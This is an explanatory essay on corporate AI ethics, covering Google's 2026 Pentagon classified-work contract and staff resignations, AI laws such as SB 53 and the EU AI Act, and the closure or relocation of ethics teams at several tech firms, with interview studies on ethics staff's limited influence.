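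On 27 April, Google signed a contract that allowed the Pentagon to use its models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The same day, more than 600 employees sent Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse. According to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, the contract states that the models "should not be used" for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. It also gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions by the government. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not", unlike "shall not", imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

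The human oversight condition is also loose. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, noted that it does not necessarily put a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* adds that Google agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. But OpenAI says it kept full control of its safety systems under its own agreement. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks.

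The 2018 protest had succeeded with a similar method, but this one failed. In an interview for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan, a former employee who had resigned over Project Maven, blamed layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry for weakening employees' position. She also said that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists and the internal social network that staff once used to organise. The letter had gathered about a thousand signatures by early May, well short of the thousands in 2018. Refusal had also become riskier for the company, because the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic and several competitors were ready to do the work.

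Turner and René Mayrhofer, a security leader who describes himself as a pacifist, both resigned in June. Mayrhofer wrote that the classified agreement conflicted with his beliefs, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has 'Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August. He had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, but Turner acknowledges that no public information links Dean's departure to the Pentagon agreement.

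In October 2026 the BBC reported two more resignations from DeepMind. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, said the company's growing military work made her ashamed to work there, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, called Google's oversight "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified settings. He was particularly concerned that Google seems to know little about how the Pentagon uses its models. Outsiders know even less, and IBTimes UK notes that the reporting does not establish that Google's models independently select targets.

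Employees who resign show the public that some well-informed people distrust the safeguards, but the company then loses those people. Employees who stayed have asked for something more durable. According to Fortune (2026), the DeepMind workers who sought union recognition in May wanted an independent ethics oversight body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

### Google's defence

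Google disputed that it had abandoned its values. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote in a memo to staff that the company had worked with defence departments since its early years and was proud to do so. He argued that by staying involved Google could help democracies benefit from responsible technology, and that if it withdrew, governments would still use AI, perhaps from a supplier with weaker principles. Walker agreed that AI was not appropriate for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight, as Teknofilo's *Google se enorgullece de su acuerdo con el Pentágono* reports.

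After the October resignations, a spokesperson told the BBC that Google reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes compliance with its AI principles. The spokesperson added that employees have dedicated channels for raising concerns and that strict policies protect them from retaliation. Liguori disputed the last point, saying that people were scared to speak.

Walker makes a serious argument for working with the military. Many people who reject pacifism would agree that an elected government should have access to good technology, and if a company refuses a contract, a rival might simply take it. But this is not a reason to leave the limits that Walker himself endorsed without legal force. Google could have accepted the contract and asked for binding "shall not" wording on those limits.

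Turner had drafted a proposal of this kind. His 25-page framework combined binding limits with a review body under Google's chief scientist. The body could delay a contract by up to 10 days but could not veto it. A yearly report to all AI employees would have to disclose any case in which managers overruled the body. Hassabis referred the proposal to senior policy staff, and Turner says they never evaluated it. The Pentagon might well have rejected it, as it rejected Anthropic's limits, so Google may have had to choose between weak limits and no contract. That would explain Google's decision, but it would not make the limits any stronger.

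### What the pledge changed

While it was in force, the pledge probably helped keep Google out of at least one large contract, and it gave employees a text to cite when they objected to others. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract, Project Maven, in 2018. The pledge may have contributed to this reluctance even after it ended. But the staff protest that led to the pledge may deserve more of the credit, because Google decided to leave Maven under pressure from employees before it published the pledge.

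The pledge might not have stopped the 2026 agreement even if Google had kept it, because a general-purpose model that the Pentagon uses for planning and intelligence does not clearly have injury as its "principal purpose or implementation". Even without the pledge, Google has since withdrawn from bidding for a drone contract, which Turner takes as a sign that its ethics review can still stop some projects.

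On this evidence, the 2018 pledge looks more like a weak commitment than "ethics washing". Google gave up Project Maven, and its principles were at least part of why it gave up a much larger contract, but the commitment lasted only until the company's managers judged it too burdensome. The claim that the principles "haven't changed" is closer to ethics washing, because it offers the reassurance of the old list without its restrictions.

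Anthropic's refusal shows that companies do not always give way, although the company loosened its own safety policy in the same month. Its limits on military use had the advantage of being terms in an existing contract as well as values on a website. Turner admires the refusal but concludes that society cannot rely on people with ethical motives to stand firm. That conclusion is reasonable, since two companies faced similar pressure and responded differently.

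### How a principle becomes an obligation

A principle becomes an obligation when it sets a duty specific enough to break, someone outside the company can find out whether the company has broken it, and the penalty is large enough to matter. For the imaginary recruitment tool, a general promise of fairness would not settle whether the 12-point gap between men and women is acceptable. A numerical limit would, but the company could still keep the figures to itself. If an inspector could demand the figures, the company would have to disclose the gap, and a fine or a ban on sales would give it a reason to fix the tool.

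The Pentagon agreement lacks a binding duty, a way for Google to detect a breach, and a remedy. Its "should not" wording creates no duty. Changing it to "shall not" would create one, but Google would still struggle to detect a breach on a classified network. For this reason, the employees who signed the April letter argued that only refusing all classified work could guarantee that Google stayed out of harmful uses. An inspector with security clearance might be able to detect breaches, but Google would also need a remedy, such as the right to end the contract.

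Mittelstadt proposed adding a penalty by licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with police face recognition. An engineer who ignored the rules could then lose their livelihood, as a doctor can. But large teams build these systems, and he concedes that a failure can rarely be traced to one person. He therefore also wanted rules for organisations. Otherwise, an individual could be blamed for a decision that the company's business model made likely.

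A company's published promise can already have some legal force. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, which might include a company that claims to follow a safeguard it has abandoned. But this gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, and they can still withdraw a promise openly, as Google did.

### Laws that create obligations

California's SB 53 goes further by making a developer's own safety promises binding. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Google faced no such duty when it deleted its weapons pledge. But the developer still writes the framework, so a cautious lawyer could draft one that is easy to comply with, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

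Unlike a company's own principles, the EU's AI Act imposes legal duties. Developers of systems for uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment, must check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them. They must also manage other risks and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The Act does not set a maximum gap in results between groups, and the developer of a recruitment tool normally carries out the initial assessment itself. But national authorities can investigate afterwards and order a company to withdraw a product.

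The penalties are also much larger. A company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be €3 billion. If it put its chance of receiving the maximum fine at one in ten, its expected cost would be €300 million. Under SB 53, the same chance of a maximum fine for a single violation would have an expected cost of $100,000, which is trivial compared with a contract worth $200 million.

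The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. A legislature can therefore weaken its own commitments too, though only through a public vote. Existing laws against discrimination in hiring apply in the meantime.

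Illinois will require developers of frontier models to undergo audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. SB 53 has no such requirement. An audit could show whether the company behind the research assistant had run the pathogen tests it promised. Its value will depend on the auditor's access and independence, and on whether a bad report has consequences.

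The EU's high-risk duties cover the imaginary recruitment tool, but they were not designed to find out whether the imaginary research assistant can help make a weapon. The AI Act leaves that danger to separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Auditors checking for catastrophic risk under the Illinois law could examine the research assistant, but they would have no reason to look at who gets a job interview.

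Military use largely falls outside these laws. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The limits on Google's work on classified networks therefore depend mainly on the laws that govern the military and on a contract that Google cannot enforce.

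## What happened to AI ethics teams at large technology firms

When no law enforces a company's principles, employees have to insist on them, and companies hired ethics teams partly to do that. Between 2020 and 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Twitter and the Amazon-owned streaming service Twitch dismissed, broke up or relocated some of these teams, or lost the people who led them. These events rarely ended a company's ethics work, though news reports often made it sound as if they had.

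### Five outcomes that look alike in the news

If a company dismissed its whole ethics team, it would lose the team's knowledge of its products. If it instead dissolved the team and moved everyone into product groups, they would keep their jobs, and some might gain influence by working beside the engineers. But they would no longer share a manager who could take complaints to senior executives, and their new managers would have launch dates to meet.

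The company could also move the whole team to another division. Its members would stay together, but someone else would set their budget and decide how early they saw new products. If only the two leaders left, the other 18 would still have their jobs but might lose the people who had defended their work. The company could also enlarge the team to 30, but a larger team would not necessarily have more say.

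These outcomes (staff dismissed, team dissolved and staff reassigned, team moved, leaders lost, team enlarged) often occur together. A company might close one ethics team in the same year it enlarges another, so it is safer to classify each event than to give the whole company a single label.

### Google's external council, 2019

Google's first public failure in this area involved outside advisers. On 26 March 2019 it announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year and advise on matters such as face recognition and fairness. The members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

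More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove James because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, turned down his seat. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, saying that the council could not work as intended in the current environment and that the company would look for other ways to get outside opinions.

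The council never met, so it provides no evidence of how Google would have treated unwelcome advice. Its design was also weak. Google chose the members, gave them no announced power to delay a product, and could end the arrangement at any time. Wagner's criteria for a serious ethical commitment include independent external oversight, which the council would hardly have provided even if it had lasted.

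### The departures of Gebru and Mitchell

Google's Ethical AI team researched the social effects of AI and advised the company on its products. The team began in 2017, when two colleagues asked Margaret Mitchell to become their manager, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, said it existed because Mitchell had pushed for it, not because of Google's generosity. Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, joined as co-lead in September 2018.

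Google took some of the team's advice and resisted the rest. In the spring of 2020, Gebru wanted to examine data that Waymo, a self-driving car company with the same parent as Google, had already made public, to see whether pedestrian detection depended on skin tone. This applied the question of *Gender Shades* to a product whose errors could kill someone. Google's lawyers asked the team to speak to Waymo first. Waymo's staff then asked why the researchers were interested in skin colour and what they would do with the results, and months passed before the project could go ahead. Waymo told Bloomberg that it wanted any conclusions to be reliable and meaningful.

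The final dispute concerned *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models by Gebru, Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and others. One risk it described was that such models absorb prejudice from the internet text they learn from. It repeatedly mentioned BERT, a language model Google then used in its search engine. In November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a vice-president in Google's research division, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it.

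Gebru refused and set out conditions, saying she would find a suitable last day if Google could not meet them. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru maintains that she never resigned. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, defended the decision, saying that the paper ignored research on reducing bias in language models and that the authors had not given Google the usual time to review it. The authors replied that they had shown it to others at the company, and several researchers said that Google did not enforce the deadline evenly.

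*Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) reported on 18 February 2021 that Google had put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak. The next day Google dismissed Mitchell, accusing her of copying confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had been using a program to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* describes both Gebru's and Mitchell's exits as dismissals, but Google accepts that description only for Mitchell's.

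On either account, the team lost its leaders, but how far the paper alone was responsible is less clear. The two women had complained for two years to Dean and other managers about harassment and the treatment of women in the research division, though Google disputes many of these accounts. The paper may therefore have ended a relationship that was already failing. Even so, any researcher who stayed could see that they risked their job by writing a critical paper on language models.

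Samy Bengio, a senior manager whom the team considered an ally, resigned in April. Dean's approval rating from his own staff on diversity and inclusion fell 27 points in a year, to 62 per cent. But the team survived, and a Google spokesman said the company had "hundreds of people working on responsible AI". In May, Croak announced a plan to double her group to 200 researchers. Google's ethics work could therefore have appeared to grow throughout the affair if measured by the number of employees.

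### Google's reorganisations before 2026

The Responsible Innovation team checked products against Google's principles, a more practical job than Ethical AI's. Jen Gennai, who co-wrote those principles, set up the team in 2018. Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* describes its staff as experts in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice. In January 2024 Wired reported that Gennai had left her post and that Google was splitting up the team and moving most of it to Trust and Safety, which handles abuse of Google's services.

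In April, Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that Google had moved several responsibility teams to Trust and Safety and would now move the responsible AI teams in Google Research to DeepMind. He wanted them "closer to where the models are built and scaled" and expected the changes to clarify who was accountable at each stage. He also promised standard launch requirements for AI features and more investment in red teaming.

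Google presented the changes in the memo as a way to improve "velocity and execution", so safety was not their only purpose. The memo ended with a warning that the workplace was not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics. Google had dismissed 28 employees that week after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel.

Google ended up with one group in Trust and Safety and another in DeepMind. Their heads, Laurie Richardson and Helen King, signed *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (2026), Google's yearly account of its work under its AI principles. In it, they described 2025 as the year AI became a proactive partner to its users. King also co-chaired DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body that, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, evaluates the laboratory's research and projects.

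### The move to global affairs, 2026

In August 2026 DeepMind lost much of its separate leadership. Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would stop running the laboratory day to day and become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice-president, not chief executive, and reports to Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

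Later that month Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that in early September Google would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The other published accounts derive from her report, so they do not confirm it independently. However, her report has a good documentary basis. Drecksler (2026) notes in *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* that Woo reviewed the internal email announcing the change, and Blueprint for Free Speech adds in *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* that the newspaper also saw discussions on an internal message board.

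The team tested models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studied how chatbots affect users, including their psychological state. These two kinds of work are usually kept separate in this field. A company could ask such a team to check whether the imaginary research assistant would help with pathogens or cause more ordinary harms.

Some members feared the move would make their research less independent. They also expected to see less of the work of the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, which would make it harder to know what to look for. Several asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also mentions internal concern that the team would get worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models.

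Google answered that many of its teams work on AI safety and that bringing the responsibility teams together would strengthen their influence on models and products. King gave staff an assurance about headcount and computing power, which matter because testing a large model takes a lot of both. But the staff's main complaints were about access and independence, which a team can lose without losing any people or computing power.

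Google's explanation is also in some tension with the one it gave in 2024, when Pichai argued that responsibility staff would work better near the people who build the models. Two years later the company argued that they would work better near one another. Either arrangement can be reasonable, but the second gives up part of the advantage that Google claimed for the first. For example, a tester who finds that this month's model gives better advice on growing a pathogen than last month's did will want to know what changed in the training. She might learn this over lunch if she works in the same laboratory as the developers, but from another division she may have to submit a request and may not know which question to ask.

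Independence is more complicated, because the team could need it from two groups. Inside DeepMind, the testers worked for the organisation that wanted to release the models, so leaving might free them from some pressure to approve a launch. In global affairs, they will work for the division that argues with governments about how to regulate those models, and a worrying test result could become evidence for a law that the division opposes. Kent Walker, who runs global affairs, also defended the classified agreement with the Pentagon.

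In the fivefold classification, this team counts as moved. Nobody reported dismissals, and DeepMind kept some safety staff in the research groups that stayed behind, though some headlines may have suggested otherwise. The staff voiced their fears before the move, so these are informed predictions rather than evidence of damage. Better evidence would compare how early the team received new models, and how often its findings changed a release, before and after September 2026.

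### Microsoft: one team closed, another enlarged

Microsoft had two central AI ethics groups. The Office of Responsible AI writes the company's rules and reviews sensitive cases. The Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply those rules to product decisions. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had eliminated Ethics and Society.

The Microsoft team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022 Microsoft reassigned most of them to other groups, leaving about seven. According to a recording that Platformer obtained, John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president for AI, told the team that senior executives were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined because the pressure had not changed. He described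 the reorganisation as a shift of responsibility to the product teams. On 6 March 2023 Microsoft told the remaining members that it was closing the team as part of 10,000 job cuts.

Microsoft reassigned most of the team and dismissed the rest five months later. The dismissals attracted most of the attention, although the reassignments affected about three times as many people.

Former members told Platformer that product teams often could not tell how the official principles applied to their work, and that Ethics and Society had shown them how. One of the team's last projects was a memo on Bing Image Creator, which generates images from text prompts. The memo warned that the tool could imitate living artists so well that they would lose work, and suggested blocking the use of their names as prompts. Employees said Microsoft launched a trial version without this protection. Microsoft said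 it had changed the tool before launch in response to the memo.

Microsoft replied to the report by pointing to growth elsewhere in the company. Natasha Crampton, who heads the Office of Responsible AI, wrote in May 2023 that nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. A year later the company counted more than 400, over half of them full time. If both counts used the same definitions, the full-time staff grew by at least 55 per cent to more than 200 people, far more than Ethics and Society ever had.

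The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft decides whom to count, and it can raise the figure by giving an existing employee a new job description. It is also unclear from the numbers whether anyone took over the work of turning rules into designs. But the Office's caseload has grown too, with Microsoft reporting about 300 submissions for Sensitive Use review in 2023 and more than 450 cases in the twelve months to June 2026. Microsoft appears to have kept the people who write and enforce rules and given up a separate group of specialists who had worked alongside designers, so the closure does not mean that it abandoned ethics work.

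### Meta: from ethics teams to automated reviews

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team. About two dozen engineers, ethicists and other specialists had worked on possible harms from Meta's products. Meta said that it remained committed to the team's goals and that most members would do similar work elsewhere in the company, although it did not guarantee them new jobs.

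In November 2023 Meta also dissolved its Responsible AI team, which had existed since 2019. The technology news site The Information reported that most of the staff would join the group building generative AI products and the rest would work on AI infrastructure. Meta said the staff would continue to support responsible AI across the company. Business Insider had already reported that layoffs earlier in the year had severely reduced the team, and that it had little autonomy because it had to negotiate at length with other departments before acting on an idea. The reassignment may therefore have ended an arrangement that was not working well, but it also put the staff under managers whose main task was to build the products.

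In May 2025 NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported on internal documents in which Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. Human reviewers had previously examined most new features for threats to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of dangerous content. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision from an AI system, along with any requirements the team must meet before launch.

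Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex problems. NPR found from the documents that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive subjects, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, who led the Responsible Innovation team until 2022, saw some merit in automation but warned that product managers are not privacy experts and that self-assessment can turn into box-ticking. According to the documents, decisions about products in the European Union would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland, which suggests that legal duties protected human review where they applied.

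In October 2025 Meta dismissed staff from its risk organisation, reportedly more than 100 people, saying that automated checks had reduced the need for them. Many of them worked on privacy compliance, so they were not an ethics team in the usual sense. But they did some of the work that companies usually cite when they close an ethics team and promise to continue its work in other ways.

A consistent program may catch things that a human reviewer with 50 cases a week would miss. But if a program handles 90 per cent of 1,000 cases and wrongly passes 1 per cent of those, nine risky features will go out without human review. Whether that is worse than before depends on how many risky features the human reviewers used to miss, which Meta has not published.

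### Twitter and Twitch

Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability group, led by Rumman Chowdhury, had an unusually good record of publishing results that embarrassed the company. It ran the bias bounty on Twitter's image-cropping software. In 2021 its members also published a study showing that Twitter's ranking algorithm boosted politicians on the right more than those on the left in six of the seven countries examined.

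Of all the cases, Twitter's best fits the popular picture of a company that fires its ethicists. Elon Musk bought the company in late October 2022 and dismissed about half of its roughly 7,500 employees on 4 November. All but one member of the ethics team lost their jobs. Musk said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Joan Deitchman, a manager on the team, wrote that its work on transparency and algorithmic amplification was gone.

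The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that Twitch had cut its ethical AI team and made the teams building AI products accountable for bias. The report did not give the size of the team. Twitch declined to comment on the decision. It was laying off about 400 people at the time, which it attributed to slower growth than expected. Similar work continued at Amazon, Twitch's owner, whose cloud computing division has its own responsible AI specialists.

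### The cases side by side

| Team | Date | Outcome | People affected | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI | December 2020 – February 2021 | Leaders lost | 2 | Gebru resigned (she denies it); Mitchell broke data rules |
| Google, Croak's group | May 2021 | Team enlarged (planned) | About 100 to be added | Commitment to responsible AI |
| Google, Responsible Innovation and Research's responsible AI teams | January – April 2024 | Teams moved, one of them split up | Not published | Clearer accountability, closer contact with models |
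| Google, DeepMind's AI responsibility team | September 2026 | Team moved | About 90 | Responsibility teams closer together |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | October 2022 | Mostly dissolved, staff reassigned | About 23 | Responsibility moves to product teams |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | March 2023 | Staff dismissed | About 7 | Part of 10,000 job cuts |
| Microsoft, all responsible AI staff | May 2023 – May 2024 | Enlarged | From nearly 350 to more than 400 | Investment in responsible AI |
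| Meta, Responsible Innovation | September 2022 | Team dissolved, most staff to be reassigned | About 24 | Similar work continues elsewhere |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Team dissolved, staff reassigned | Not published | Staff closer to product development |
| Meta, risk reviewers | October 2025 | Staff dismissed | Reportedly more than 100 | Automated checks |
| Twitter, machine learning ethics | November 2022 | Staff dismissed | All but one | Financial losses |
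| Twitch, ethical AI | March 2023 | Staff dismissed | Not published | General job cuts |

Microsoft and Twitch made product teams responsible for problems that an ethics team used to handle, and Meta moved most of its Responsible AI staff into a product group. Engineers who own a problem can fix it without waiting for advice, but this arrangement removes the colleague who has no stake in the launch. In the fairness review described earlier, a team had to choose its own limit for the gap between groups, and a team can more easily choose a generous limit when nobody outside it will ask about the choice.

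### Missing figures

A dozen events at five companies are not a representative sample. Journalists are much more likely to report a closure than a new position, so news coverage can be badly misleading. Suppose that 40 companies have ethics teams, and that in one year 4 close theirs and 12 expand theirs. If journalists report three in four closures but only one in twenty expansions, they will on average publish five stories about closures for every story about an expansion, even though expansions were three times as common.

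Some losses also go unreported. Platformer reported the October 2022 cut at Microsoft only after the final closure five months later. A hiring freeze, or a decision not to replace someone who leaves, may never become news. The reporting bias probably still exaggerates closures in general, but nobody can say by how much.

Nobody appears to have published a yearly count of ethics staff at the same companies, using the same definitions, although such a count would settle much of this. Surveys of employers come closest. In a McKinsey survey published in March 2025, 13 per cent of respondents said their organisation had hired AI compliance specialists in the past year, and 6 per cent said it had hired AI ethics specialists. The respondents came from many kinds of business that use AI, so their answers are weak evidence about the few companies that build the most advanced models. The survey figures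 also cover hiring but not departures. The higher figure for compliance fits Microsoft's choice to keep its rule-writers, and is what one would expect as AI laws come into force.

Wider layoffs in the industry also make it harder to tell why companies cut their ethics teams. Twitter cut half its workforce, so its ethics team would probably have lost people even if Musk had valued it. Microsoft cut less than 5 per cent of its employees but everyone who was left in Ethics and Society. That looks like a deliberate choice, although companies often close small teams entirely instead of cutting every team equally. Meta dissolved Responsible Innovation two months before its first mass layoff, so that layoff does not explain the decision, though the company was already trying to cut costs.

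It is even harder to show that a closure made products more harmful. Hickey and colleagues (2025) found that the weekly rate of hate speech on Twitter was about 50 per cent higher in the months after Musk's purchase than before it. But Musk also cut the moderation staff and restored many banned accounts, and the ethics team had mostly worked on algorithms rather than moderation. Its dismissal could explain all, some or none of the increase. A stronger test would resemble the repeat audit of the face classifiers, with the same measurements on the same product before and after a team closed. Outsiders would need to start measuring before they knew a closure was coming.

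Most of these closures probably had little direct effect on catastrophic risk. The teams at Twitter, Twitch and Meta mainly studied bias, transparency and harm to users, so they were unlikely to discover that a model could help someone build a weapon. The DeepMind team is the clear exception, because it tested models for that kind of ability. If its members are right that they lost access to the developers, Google could miss a dangerous ability in a new model even though it dismissed none of the testers.

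## Why ethics staff have little authority: the interview studies

The DeepMind testers feared losing touch with the developers because reviewers like them often depend on those contacts. Few ethics staff can order changes to a product, so most have to persuade people to make them. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from confidential interviews, and three studies from 2020 to 2024 describe the problem in detail.

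### Who the researchers spoke to

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. They recruited people they could reach and asked them to recommend others. Twenty-one of the interviewees worked in the United States. Eleven did their ethics work as volunteers on top of another job, and 14 worked alone. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author, later led Twitter's ethics team.

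For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues held 25 interviews, 21 of them with current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting companies. They also spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. They had approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy.

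For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 professionals at eight companies, all based in the United States, between February and July 2023. They recruited participants through LinkedIn, personal contacts and online ethics groups. They excluded lawyers and pure researchers because they wanted to know whether ethics work changed products.

### One launch and five obstacles

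An applied scientist in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues worked for a company that had clear ethics guidelines and a release procedure. Before a major launch, the scientist's team heard that it had three months until the product shipped and that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

The same scientist described the release of a generative AI product, possibly the same launch. The ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs because people could misuse them. The product team refused because it saw the function as an exciting feature to sell. After bargaining, it kept the disputed function but accepted more cautious settings elsewhere in the system.

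The ethics team therefore got some changes, but the product team decided which ones. The three studies suggest five reasons why such negotiations tend to end this way.

The first is the launch date. Executives set it, often with investors in mind, and product teams tend to call in ethics staff after they have trained the model. Product teams had not given the scientist's team access to a version that matched what customers would use, so the scientist had to write scripts to collect the system's outputs. If the team had 13 weeks, and this work took two and testing took eight, three would remain for repairs, which is enough time to add a filter but probably not to collect new training data. One company rushed out a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems.

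Performance measures make it even harder for ethics staff to win a delay. Suppose the disputed function earns $2 million a quarter and has a 1 in 100 chance each quarter of causing a scandal that costs $500 million. The expected loss is $5 million a quarter, more than the function earns, so the company should restrict it. But in 99 quarters out of 100, a manager who keeps the function reports $2 million more than one who restricts it, and the restriction has no visible benefit. The careless choice looks better for longer when the harm is rarer, so this is a particular problem for catastrophic risk.

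A doctoral student whom Ali and colleagues call James interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team had to prove that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down, and he could not recall seeing evidence strong enough to do so. Ethics staff also have trouble proving the value of their own work. One person told Rakova and colleagues that many of the volunteers on their team struggled to fit ethics work into their performance reviews.

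Without authority or figures that support their case, ethics staff have to rely on personal persuasion. One woman said of asking engineers for help: "You're supposed to ping them, but you can't ping them too much." Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help each team make a better product. Persuasion can work well, but the most willing teams then get the most scrutiny. Academics had publicly criticised one large company several times for racial bias in its algorithms, yet a director there told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was well managed and problems rarely surfaced.

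Relying on persuasion also affects what staff ask for. Some of the staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed narrowed their requests because they expected a refusal. A count of rejected recommendations would therefore overstate their influence.

Reorganisations then break up the relationships that persuasion depends on. James had three managers during a three-month internship. If the scientist has ten useful contacts and each reorganisation moves 30% of those remaining to unrelated work, two or three are left after four reorganisations (10 × 0.7<sup>4</sup> ≈ 2.4). If a product manager promised to restrict the disputed function in the next release and was then moved, the successor might not know about the promise and would have little reason to keep it.

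The scientist could still have complained to senior executives, but people who object loudly take a personal risk. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected to discover a serious problem around a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Several people said the risk was greater for colleagues from marginalised groups, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. An objection can also use up goodwill an ethics worker needs for the next product, so a sensible person might object only in the worst cases.

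Not everyone in these jobs wants more power. The applied scientist was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but thought product managers should make the final decision because they also had to consider benefits to users and costs. Several others saw their role as providing information. They may sincerely hold these views, or they may have adjusted their ambitions to what the company allowed.

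### What worked

Ethics staff did better when they joined projects early. A minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked for companies that required product teams to complete an impact assessment at the start and then sent any "sensitive use" to a committee for approval. They mostly liked the arrangement. In Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), Sanna Ali also favours it but warns that a product team might tick the boxes for steps it is willing to take and ignore the hard questions.

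One such review that Ahlawat and colleagues heard about was optional at first, and ethics staff had to go from team to team asking people to take part. With support from senior managers, it later became a release requirement, alongside the privacy and security reviews. At some companies, senior leaders read the resulting documents closely enough to question whether a team had cherry-picked its data.

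Legal duties had the strongest effect. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who called something a regulatory requirement could override any amount of disagreement from executives. Crises also gave ethics staff temporary power. During a period of public unrest or an election, product teams became more willing to cooperate, and one engineer's emergency tool for sorting sensitive content grew into a broader project. Volunteers sometimes achieved lasting change too. In several cases that Rakova and colleagues recorded, volunteers investigated possible bias in models that were about to be released, which led the company to create a full-time team.

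Technical tools had a more mixed record. One ethics team added a fairness measure to the platform its company used to compare versions of a product, so engineers would see it automatically. But a team member said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

Ahlawat and colleagues found that, overall, companies act when the law requires it, when the change improves the product, or when a scandal has begun. They call this "minimum viable ethics". A manager who worked on fairness said that if a project conflicted with product goals and addressed no near-term legal risk, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

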